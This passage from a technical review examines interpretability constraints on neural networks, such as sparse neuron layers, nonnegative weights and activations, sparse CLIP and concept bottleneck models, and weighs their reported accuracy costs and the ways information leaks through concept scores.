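Schug also ran an IsoFLOP comparison of the new layer with two kinds of dense layer, a standard mixture of experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. The compute budgets were 10^17, 6 × 10^17, 10^18 and 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, and the models had up to 4 billion parameters. At every budget, the new layer's perplexity was competitive with or better than the alternatives'. Schug tuned the learning rate and other training settings on a dense model, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the new layer.

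The result fits the theory of superposition, which predicts that a model has less need for shared neurons when it uses compute only for active neurons. But the largest compute budget tested equals the smallest in the Chinchilla study. An IsoFLOP comparison also does not account for training time, which can differ on current chips even when FLOPs are equal, or for the storage needed for billions of rarely used weights.

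The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug used the set of gate values at each token to characterise the computation there, then searched other stories for similar sets. The closest matches for "dog" included "cat", "kitten" and "mouse", and those for the name "Max" included other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and seemed unrelated.

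Schug then tested whether the selected neurons matter for simple facts. Given "The turtle was", for example, the model should predict "slow". Replacing the model's gate values with those from a sentence about a different noun shifted the prediction towards that noun's adjective, but only moderately. The model may also store such facts elsewhere, for example in the weights that convert tokens into vectors. The study did not measure how many neurons have a single meaning or compare the model with a dense one. Schug cites Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), who found that expert neurons tend to be less polysemantic in more sparsely activated mixtures.

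### Do single-meaning neurons help or hurt?

Most of these methods are meant to make neurons more monosemantic, even if this reduces performance. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Towards Emergence* that monosemantic neurons limit a model's performance. They examined Pythia models of six sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that neurons were less monosemantic in larger models. They reasoned that suppressing monosemantic neurons might give a smaller model some of the advantages of a larger one. Earlier work had tried this while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters. Wang, Di and colleagues did it while pretraining models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and report that it was effective.

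Their method finds the neurons to suppress with a score that compares a neuron's current output, z, with its usual behaviour:

score = (z − average)² / variance.

A neuron that outputs 10 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest scores 98 on that input. If it outputs 10 for three unrelated inputs in a hundred, it scores 32 on each, and if it outputs 10 for half of them, it scores about 1. Rare activations score highly whether or not they share a meaning. The researchers checked that known monosemantic neurons score highly on their own concepts, but this doesn't rule out high scores for polysemantic neurons that activate rarely. Suppressing extreme activations might also help training for reasons unrelated to meaning.

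Neuron splitting could also explain the trend with size. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seems to split into several narrower ones in a larger model. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers was replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Wang, Di and colleagues tested for broad categories such as programming languages, so a neuron for one character would be active on only a small part of such a category and could look less monosemantic even though its meaning had become more precise.

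In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) present evidence that single-meaning neurons can be useful. They trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct answer, without labelling which cluster an input came from. Many neurons still specialized in one cluster, and some of these were active mostly on inputs from it. The latter made up about 10% of the active neurons in ReLU networks and about 42% in networks with ReGLU, a gated version of ReLU. As the number of clusters grew, the networks needed less data than methods that learn one shared set of features for all inputs.

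The comparison was with those other methods, though, not with a similar network whose neurons had several meanings. The networks also had 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, so there was little need for clusters to share neurons. The same caution applies to the toy networks that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger made more monosemantic at equal loss. When neurons are plentiful, giving each a single meaning may not reduce performance and may even improve it. When a language model has a fixed number of neurons and they can no longer be shared, performance can fall, as it did for SoLU without LayerNorm.

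The neurons in ordinary language models may already be more useful for interpretation than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They set everything outside a candidate circuit to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also removed only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly and were about as small as circuits built from SAE features.

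Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they often used the output of an MLP layer, where its neurons are already mixed together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. Second, they estimated each neuron's contribution with a noisier method than RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the given text. Using RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

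The neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily monosemantic. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in another text, and the main comparison covers only four simple sentence patterns. But interpreting these neurons required no constraint or extra training, so the model's performance did not change. Researchers who claim that a constraint makes neurons easier to use should therefore analyse the unconstrained baseline with equally good tools, or they may credit the constraint with a benefit that the baseline already has.

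## Nonnegative weights and activations

If three neurons add 2, −4 and 2 to a fruit's ripeness score, the total is zero, the same as if none of them had responded. A nonnegativity constraint prevents such cancellation because each part can only add to the total or leave it unchanged. No part can therefore contribute more than the whole. Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, gives cancelling terms as one reason neural networks are hard to follow.

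The best-known demonstration is nonnegative matrix factorization, which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied to photographs of faces in 1999. The method approximates a table of data, V, by the product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H.

Each column of V lists the pixel brightnesses of one face. Each column of W is a component image, and H records how much of each component a face contains. No component can remove brightness that another has added. A component that looks like a whole face therefore fits most other faces badly, while one that covers only the mouth can be used in many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) that each of Lee and Seung's components covered one region of the face. The components from principal component analysis, which allows negative entries, had no clear meaning.

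A nonnegativity constraint can apply to a neural network's weights, its activations or both. If a ReLU network produces activations of (2, 0, 1) for a peach, they meet the constraint, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the network's output weights are 1, −1 and 2, the −1 violates the constraint on weights. Banning negative weights limits what a network can compute far more than banning negative activations does.

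### What a network loses without negative weights

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that a network without negative weights can compute only functions that never decrease when an input increases. With nonnegative weights, increasing any of a neuron's inputs cannot decrease their weighted sum, whatever the neuron's bias. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as that sum increases, so the neuron's output cannot decrease either. The same argument applies to every later layer.

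Such a network cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. From (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) the inputs only rise, but XOR goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The network's output F must satisfy

F(0, 0) ≤ F(1, 0) ≤ F(1, 1),

so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. It also cannot pick out a class that occupies a closed region, such as fruit of medium softness and medium sweetness.

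In some tasks this restriction excludes nothing useful. If a higher reading really should never lower the score, the best model already satisfies it.

### Negated inputs and other repairs

A designer can restore XOR by supplying each input together with its negation:

XOR(x, y) = ReLU(x + (1−y) − 1) + ReLU((1−x) + y − 1).

One neuron responds only to (1, 0) and the other only to (0, 1). Every weight is 1, and the negative constants are allowed because the constraint covers only weights. Meeting the constraint this way doubles the input width, and therefore the number of weights in the first layer.

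The same construction works for any function of yes-or-no inputs, with one neuron for each input combination that should give a 1. Detecting whether an odd number of ten inputs are on therefore takes 512 neurons in a single layer, though a deeper network that computes each intermediate result along with its negation needs far fewer.

The repair also gives up part of the benefit, because raising x now lowers 1−x, and a reader can no longer assume that a higher x only raises the score. *Low-power scalable multilayer optoelectronic neural networks enabled with incoherent light* describes a more extreme case, in which the hardware requires nonnegative weights. Each layer computes twice as many outputs as it needs and then subtracts them in pairs. This subtraction has the same effect as negative weights, so contributions can again cancel each other.

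A classifier with a separate score for each class can solve problems that a single score with nonnegative weights cannot, because choosing the highest score in effect subtracts one score from another. For example, with two on/off inputs x and y, the score for "exactly one input is on" could be x + y, and the score for "none or both" could be 0.5 + 3 × ReLU(x + y − 1). Neither score ever falls when an input rises, but the higher score gives the right answer in all four cases.

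With continuous inputs, ReLU adds another restriction. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that ReLU networks with nonnegative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises. Such networks therefore can't represent a score that climbs quickly and then levels off. Even with negated inputs, the function stays convex, so the network can't score medium-soft fruit above both hard and soft fruit.

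Older designs avoided this problem with bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, which are harder to train because their slope is nearly zero for large inputs. Sartor and colleagues instead alternate ReLU with −ReLU(−x), which keeps negative numbers and turns positive ones into zero. They prove that a network with three hidden layers can then match any nondecreasing function at any finite set of points. Earlier nonnegative networks may therefore have lost some accuracy because of their activation functions rather than the ban on negative weights.

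### Accuracy with nonnegative weights

Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, observe that people understand complex structures by relating them to simpler concepts, and argue that nonnegative weights make a network easier to interpret in this way. In work from the same period, Zurada reports a small loss of accuracy for autoencoders with nonnegative weights, and *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) calls the loss minute on images of digits, photographs of toys and news articles. *Deep in the Bowel*, which predicts chemicals in the gut from the bacteria there, also found no serious loss, and the constraint made its network sparser.

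More recent results vary with the architecture. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares networks on images of digits, with ten runs of each. For a fully connected network, the constraint lowered median accuracy from 98.39% to 98.30%, well within the spread between runs. For a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, accuracy fell from 99.19% to 98.50%, so the error rate nearly doubled. The constraint was stricter than usual because it also excluded negative constants. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, a small classifier was slightly more accurate and learned slightly faster without the constraint.

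Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, tested nonnegative weights and activations together. Their networks classified video clips using visual and audio features extracted by other models. The researchers then removed about 90% of the weights from both kinds of network. The table shows accuracy in percent.

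| Dataset (number of classes) | One hidden layer, unconstrained | One hidden layer, nonnegative | Five hidden layers, unconstrained | Five hidden layers, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE (28) | 63.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (30) | 59.5 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 |
| VGGSound100 (100) | 61.9 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 2.0 |

With five hidden layers, the constrained networks performed close to chance. The cause was probably a training failure, since a version with extra stabilization and skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, reached 59.1% on VGGSound100 before weights were removed and 48.9% afterward. Depth is a particular problem because positive contributions accumulate from layer to layer with nothing to offset them. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports the same tendency and counters it with very small starting weights.

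These figures don't isolate the constraint, however. Inoue and colleagues also used different batch sizes, normalization and activation functions for the constrained networks.

### Nonnegative activations and contrastive learning

A network with nonnegative activations loses no expressive power if its weights can be negative, though it may need up to twice the width. Any number a equals ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), so two nonnegative neurons can represent the value of one signed neuron, and the next layer can subtract one from the other.

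The nonnegativity constraint has a larger effect where a model compares lists of activations directly, as in contrastive learning. This method trains a network to give similar lists to two altered copies of the same image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and dissimilar lists to different images. The measure of similarity is usually the dot product.

When the training loss depends only on dot products between activation vectors, the individual activations have no fixed meaning. Suppose a cat is represented by (1, 0) and a car by (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every dot product stays the same, so the loss doesn't favor the readable version. Requiring activations to be nonnegative rules out the rotated version because it contains a negative value.

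Nonnegativity also makes the lists of activations sparse. If activations can be negative, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero even though they share a feature. Without negative numbers, two lists have zero similarity only if no feature is active in both, so training switches off the features that an image lacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a ReLU to the network's final output and found that about 90% of each image's activations became zero. They also proved that, for one form of the training objective, the method is equivalent to nonnegative matrix factorization of a table recording how often two altered images come from the same original.

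To test accuracy, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Features tested | Unconstrained | Nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier layer | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Earlier layer | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Earlier layer | 68.7% | 69.4% |
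| ImageNet-100 | Final output | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, different objective | Earlier layer | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, different objective | Final output | 85.4% | 86.2% |

The constrained version scores higher in every row, but the constraint applies only to the final output, so the features in the "earlier layer" rows lack the readability it is meant to provide. Practitioners usually discard the last few layers after training because earlier features work better. Someone who wants readable features must instead use the constrained final output, which scores 86.2% in the experiment with the different objective, compared with 88.0% for the unconstrained earlier layer.

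An L1 penalty did worse than nonnegativity in the same experiment. It lowered the accuracy of the final output to 84.1% and produced almost no exact zeros, while the nonnegative features were 70% zeros.

The gain in interpretability is uneven across features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much information each feature provides about an image beyond what the other features provide. On ImageNet-100, the ten best nonnegative features scored over seven times as high as the ten best ordinary ones, but the averages over all features were almost equal. Some features never activated (86 out of 512 in one case), which wastes capacity. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) presents a method that suppresses features shared by many different images, and reports that features match meanings much more consistently with no loss of performance.

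### Sparse CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained contrastively to give a picture and its caption similar lists of activations. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's activations with those for each class name. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to the final output of a large CLIP model and widened that output 72-fold, from 768 numbers to 55,296. They trained two versions, with different levels of sparsity, on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

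| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general image sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet, one of the six | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six specialized sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming the object in a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

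Qin and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The averages support this, but the sparse model's half-point lead on the general sets depends on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where it gained 4.1 points. On the other five sets, it averaged about 0.2 points lower. It was also clearly worse at matching images with captions. The researchers suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

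In smaller experiments with 15 million pairs, nonnegativity lowered accuracy unless the output was also widened. Widening alone brought no improvement, which suggests that the constrained model doesn't do well merely because it is larger. But the full-size dense baseline did not have the wider output, which adds 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues do not determine how much of the gain comes from these extra parameters. Widening also takes more memory, and 72 times was the most that fitted on their 80-gigabyte chips.

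### The missing evidence on language models

No published study compares a large language model trained with nonnegative weights throughout against a matched baseline. The closest test is *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026), which used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced each MLP layer with one that projects a token's activations onto a fixed set of meaningful directions and processes the result with nonnegative weights. The attention layers kept their negative weights, so the model could still use them to handle words such as "not".

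Cooper and colleagues wanted to make their model more robust to attacks that insert or swap words to disrupt its output. The success rate of these attacks fell from about 69% to 19%, and the quality of the model's summaries fell only marginally. Because the researchers started from a pretrained model and measured overlap with reference summaries instead of cross-entropy loss, their result can't be converted into a compute penalty. It also doesn't show whether a model could learn as well under the constraint from the start.

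For activations, the evidence from large models concerns sparse autoencoders. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that when an autoencoder keeps only its k largest activations, forcing those to be nonnegative gives training curves indistinguishable from those without the constraint. The k largest values were almost always positive anyway, so the constraint rarely changed them.

Requiring the residual stream to be nonnegative would be a much stronger restriction, because ordinary transformers use both positive and negative values there. Removing negative entries may already explain much of the higher loss in Takahashi and colleagues' top-k language models.

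## Concept bottlenecks in image and tabular classifiers

A concept bottleneck requires a network to base its answer on scores for concepts that people have named, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". This sets in advance what each score should mean, whereas a nonnegativity constraint only limits how the parts of a network combine. On the standard set of bird photographs, one concept bottleneck model identified the right species about 80% of the time, but much of the accuracy of these models can come from other information contained in the scores.

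### Two losses and three ways to train

Researchers built such models for faces and animals before 2010, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a method that works for almost any network. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one neuron per concept.

The model then has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the second, f, turns the scores into a prediction, f(g(x)). Each part has its own loss. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the human concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

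- **Independent training.** The first part learns from images and concept labels. The second learns from the true concept labels, so in use it receives predicted scores of a kind it never met in training.
- **Sequential training.** The first part learns in the same way and is then frozen. The second learns from the predicted scores and can adapt to their errors.
- **Joint training.** Both parts learn together, to minimize task loss + λ × concept loss.

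When λ is small, joint training can shift the concept scores towards whatever helps predict the label. The model is just an ordinary network with a narrow layer when λ is zero.

The design also lets a person correct a concept score and see the prediction change. On knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with the true values cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This worked only if the scores measured the concepts they were named for. In a joint model with a very small λ, the corrections made predictions slightly worse.

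### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee dataset has 36,369 X-ray observations, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The table gives the share of birds misidentified and the root mean square error of the predicted knee grade.

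| Model | Bird error | Knee error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard model | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard model that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The joint bottleneck is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard model on birds and slightly better on knees. But the standard model was not trained on the concept labels. The model in the last row was, although it doesn't have to base its predictions on them, so it is the better matched baseline. Compared with that model, the joint bottleneck is 3.7 points less accurate on birds, or about 23% more errors, and its advantage on knees shrinks to within the variation between training runs.

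The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The link is stronger still because radiologists did not record most of the concepts for patients whose knees never reached a certain grade, and the researchers who prepared the data filled them in as zero.

Bottlenecks can also need fewer training examples. On knees, the sequential model matched the standard model with about a quarter of the data. On birds, the joint model was slightly ahead of the standard one only when data were scarce. This is the pattern that Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis predicts, since a smaller class of models has less estimation error. For a simplified linear problem in which the label depends on the input only through the concepts, Koh and colleagues derive a limit for large training sets:

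excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·s + t)/(s + t).

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, s is the noise variance in the labels and t is the noise variance in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and t a tenth of s, the limit is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error.

### The ceiling set by missing concepts

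That analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything the label depends on. If they don't, the bottleneck has a ceiling that no amount of training can raise. Suppose a shop sorts four kinds of fruit using two concepts:

| Fruit | Share of all fruit | Red | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 30% | yes | yes |
| Cherry | 20% | yes | yes |
| Strawberry | 20% | yes | no |
| Banana | 30% | no | no |

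Tomatoes and cherries have identical concept values. Even with perfect concept scores, the best the model can do with a red, round fruit is to answer "tomato", which is wrong for every cherry. In general,

ceiling = sum, over all combinations of concept values, of the share of the most common class with that combination.

In the shop, the accuracy ceiling is 30% + 20% + 30% = 80%. An unconstrained model that uses the fruit's size might reach 100%, in which case the bottleneck lowers accuracy by at least 20 points. Adding the concept "small" would remove the ceiling, but more data or a better image network would not.

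*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a tabular task in which each case is a row of seven numbers calculated from three hidden values. The concepts are whether each hidden value is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. The concepts determine the label when the first two values have the same sign, which happens half the time. Otherwise, they give only an even chance of predicting it correctly, so the maximum accuracy from the concepts alone is 75%.

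A bottleneck with yes-or-no scores reached 77.8% accuracy, which is within chance variation of its ceiling on 600 test cases. A bottleneck with soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, reached 98.4%, close to the unconstrained model's 98.5%. The soft scores exceeded the ceiling because the score for "the first value is positive" also indicates how large the value is, and the second part of the model can add two such scores. But a person who reads the scores as answers to a yes-or-no question would not see how the model reached its prediction.

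A bottleneck can also lose accuracy when its concepts are complete. In another of these tasks, the label is the XOR of two concepts, and both kinds of bottleneck scored about 51%. The part that predicts the label from the concepts was a single linear layer, which can't compute XOR.

### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose replacing each concept's score with a longer list of numbers. For every concept, the network produces one vector for the case where the concept is present and one for the case where it is absent. If p is the estimated probability that it is present, the label predictor receives the mixture

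p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent).

A person can still correct a concept by setting p to 0 or 1. In the image experiments each vector had 16 entries, so 112 concepts gave the label predictor 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

| Task | No concepts | Yes-or-no scores | Soft scores | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
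| Faces (CelebA) | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

In the face task, eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes, but the concept labels deliberately cover only six of the attributes. Six attributes have 64 combinations, so a model with yes-or-no concept scores can predict at most 64 of the classes. Concept embeddings avoid this limit and outperform even the model without concepts.

Some of that lead may come from the concept labels, which the model without concepts did not receive. The accuracy also seems to depend little on the particular concepts, since the model with embeddings still reached 76.8% when the researchers removed three quarters of the bird concepts at random. The vectors evidently contain much more information about the species than their concept names describe.

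### A residual path

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a way to convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model instead of training a new one. The method keeps the network's backbone, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each concept, it finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's concept score is its position along that direction, and a sparse linear layer turns the scores into a prediction.

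If the result is too inaccurate, they freeze the bottleneck and add a residual path, a second prediction made directly from the embedding, to supply what the concepts miss. The last two rows of the table are skin-lesion datasets scored by AUC.

| Dataset | Original model | Concepts only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
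| Birds (CUB) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With eight concepts, the bottleneck nearly matched the original model on HAM10000, but its AUC on ISIC was 0.085 lower, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that it matches the original on both skin datasets.

The residual path shrinks the gap on CIFAR-100 from 18.1 points to 2.1. This was expected, because the original CIFAR classifier and the residual path are both linear layers on the embedding, so the combined model could reproduce the original exactly, whatever concepts it used. The researchers report that the path mostly corrects wrong predictions, but they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are poor. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that, with a residual path, part of the prediction no longer depends on anything a person can read. It proposes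 training the concept-to-label layer to imitate an opaque model instead, which adds no unreadable neurons.

### Concepts written by a language model

Label-free bottlenecks are trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed concepts that were too long or too similar to a class name or to one another. CLIP, which compares images with text, scored every training image against every remaining concept. The researchers then trained a layer on top of an existing backbone so that each neuron's activity matched CLIP's scores for one concept, and dropped the neurons that matched poorly. A sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, made the prediction.

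This was the first concept bottleneck to work at the scale of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs.

| Dataset | Standard model | Standard model with sparse final layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |

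On ImageNet, the sparse final layer accounts for 1.8 points of the total 4.2-point gap, and the concepts account for the other 2.4. On Places365 and both CIFAR datasets, the bottleneck model beat a standard model that also had a sparse final layer, so the concept layer seems to have reduced the loss from sparsity on those datasets.

### How information leaks through concept scores

These gaps measure the performance lost to the constraint only if the label depends on the named concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with concepts that could not help. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and had a bottleneck model predict whether each remaining digit was odd or even. Its only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. A model using only that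 information would be right half the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

Because the training was sequential, the task did not influence the concept scores. The scores still leaked information about the task, because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the second part of the model learned which ones.

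Rounding the concept scores to yes or no limits what they reveal about the label in simple cases. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it lowered accuracy to nearly 50% on tasks where the concepts held no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounded scores can still reveal a surprising amount when there are enough of them, even if the concepts are random and meaningless.

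Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found the same with CLIP scores. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random phrases of one to five English words. A classifier using 512 random phrases was as accurate as one using the descriptions, and with 256 it was not much worse. With 64, its accuracy dropped sharply.

A small example shows why the number matters. Suppose an embedding has two entries, u and v, and two concept neurons compute random mixtures of them:

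a = 2u + v, and b = u − v.

We can recover u and v from a and b, since u = (a + b)/3 and v = (a − 2b)/3. Any linear classifier that uses u and v can therefore be rewritten to use a and b without changing its predictions, whatever a and b are named. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove the general version in *VLG-CBM*. If a random linear layer has k neurons and the embedding has d entries, the expected squared error in copying a linear classifier is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and it is zero once k reaches d.

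The label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts, while its backbone's embedding has only 2,048 entries. With a dense final layer, the model could therefore have reproduced the backbone's predictions exactly, even if the concepts had been random. Only the sparsity of the final layer prevented this.

A concept bottleneck model can classify images accurately even when its concept scores are inaccurate. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a bottleneck built on CLIP scores that classified 75.8% of birds correctly, although its concept scores were only 24.4% accurate.

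Researchers have proposed several direct measures of leakage. Most compare how much information about the label the predicted concepts contain with how much the true concepts contain. In a single run, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found nearly twice as much leakage with concept embeddings (0.098) as with a standard bottleneck (0.052). One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the label from the image rather than from the concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its bottleneck.

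### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues suggest controlling leakage by limiting how many concepts each class may use. They measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. Five random mixtures of the embedding usually aren't enough to reconstruct it, but five well-chosen concepts may be enough to recognize a class, and a person can check that many.

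Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector, which has to find each concept in the image. The table compares it with a label-free bottleneck and with a layer of random concepts. The averages cover six limits from 5 to 30. The unconstrained figures come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the same kinds of backbone.

| Concept layer | ImageNet, NEC = 5 | ImageNet, average | Birds, NEC = 5 | Birds, average |
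|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| Label-free | 60.3% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Unconstrained | 76.1% | | 76.7% | |

With a limit of five concepts per class, the label-free model's accuracy gap on ImageNet grows from 4.2 points to 15.8, while VLG-CBM's gap at the same limit is only 3.0. The measured accuracy loss from a bottleneck depends heavily on this limit, so a published accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing it.

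Showing users only the five most important concepts of a model that uses more is not a substitute for limiting the model to a few concepts, because the hidden ones can affect its predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free model's predictions on birds changed.

The limit doesn't always stop leakage. On birds, random concepts still reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, well above the label-free model. This is probably because the backbone had already been trained to recognize the same 200 species, so nearly any mixture of its outputs carries information about the species. With a CLIP backbone that had no such training, random concepts reached only 25.4%, while VLG-CBM reached 60.4%.

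VLG-CBM may also leak class information in a way the NEC doesn't measure. When its detector labels a training image, it checks only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "hooked beak" is listed for only one species, hooked beaks in photographs of other species are labeled absent, and the neuron can learn to detect the species instead of the beak.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

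CUB has a similar problem. Its original labels record what one crowdworker saw in each photograph. Because these labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species and gave every photograph of that species the same concept values. A crow photographed from behind is still labeled as having a black beak. A model can therefore score perfectly on the concepts by recognizing the species and outputting the values assigned to it.

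*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) found that species-level and image-level labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Bottleneck models match the species-level labels about 95% of the time, so they must be predicting concepts that aren't visible in the photograph.

The audit also measured how well the concepts alone predict species. Given the ground-truth concept labels for each photograph, the best of three classifiers identified 37.5% of the birds. Yan, Wang and colleagues got 47.4% with all 312 original labels. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because the labels contain mistakes and a model might score a wing more finely than "red" or "not red". But both are far below the 70% or more usually reported for bottleneck models.

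To find the source of the difference, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
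| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to the largest patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the species information in the concept scores therefore came from outside the patch. The drop in species accuracy isn't a clean measure of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, since an unconstrained model limited to small patches would also do worse, and some concepts, such as overall shape, need a wider view. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on species raised its species accuracy to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy to 71%.

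Even with small patches, a model trained on species-level labels often predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds. Training on labels for individual photographs made this much less common.

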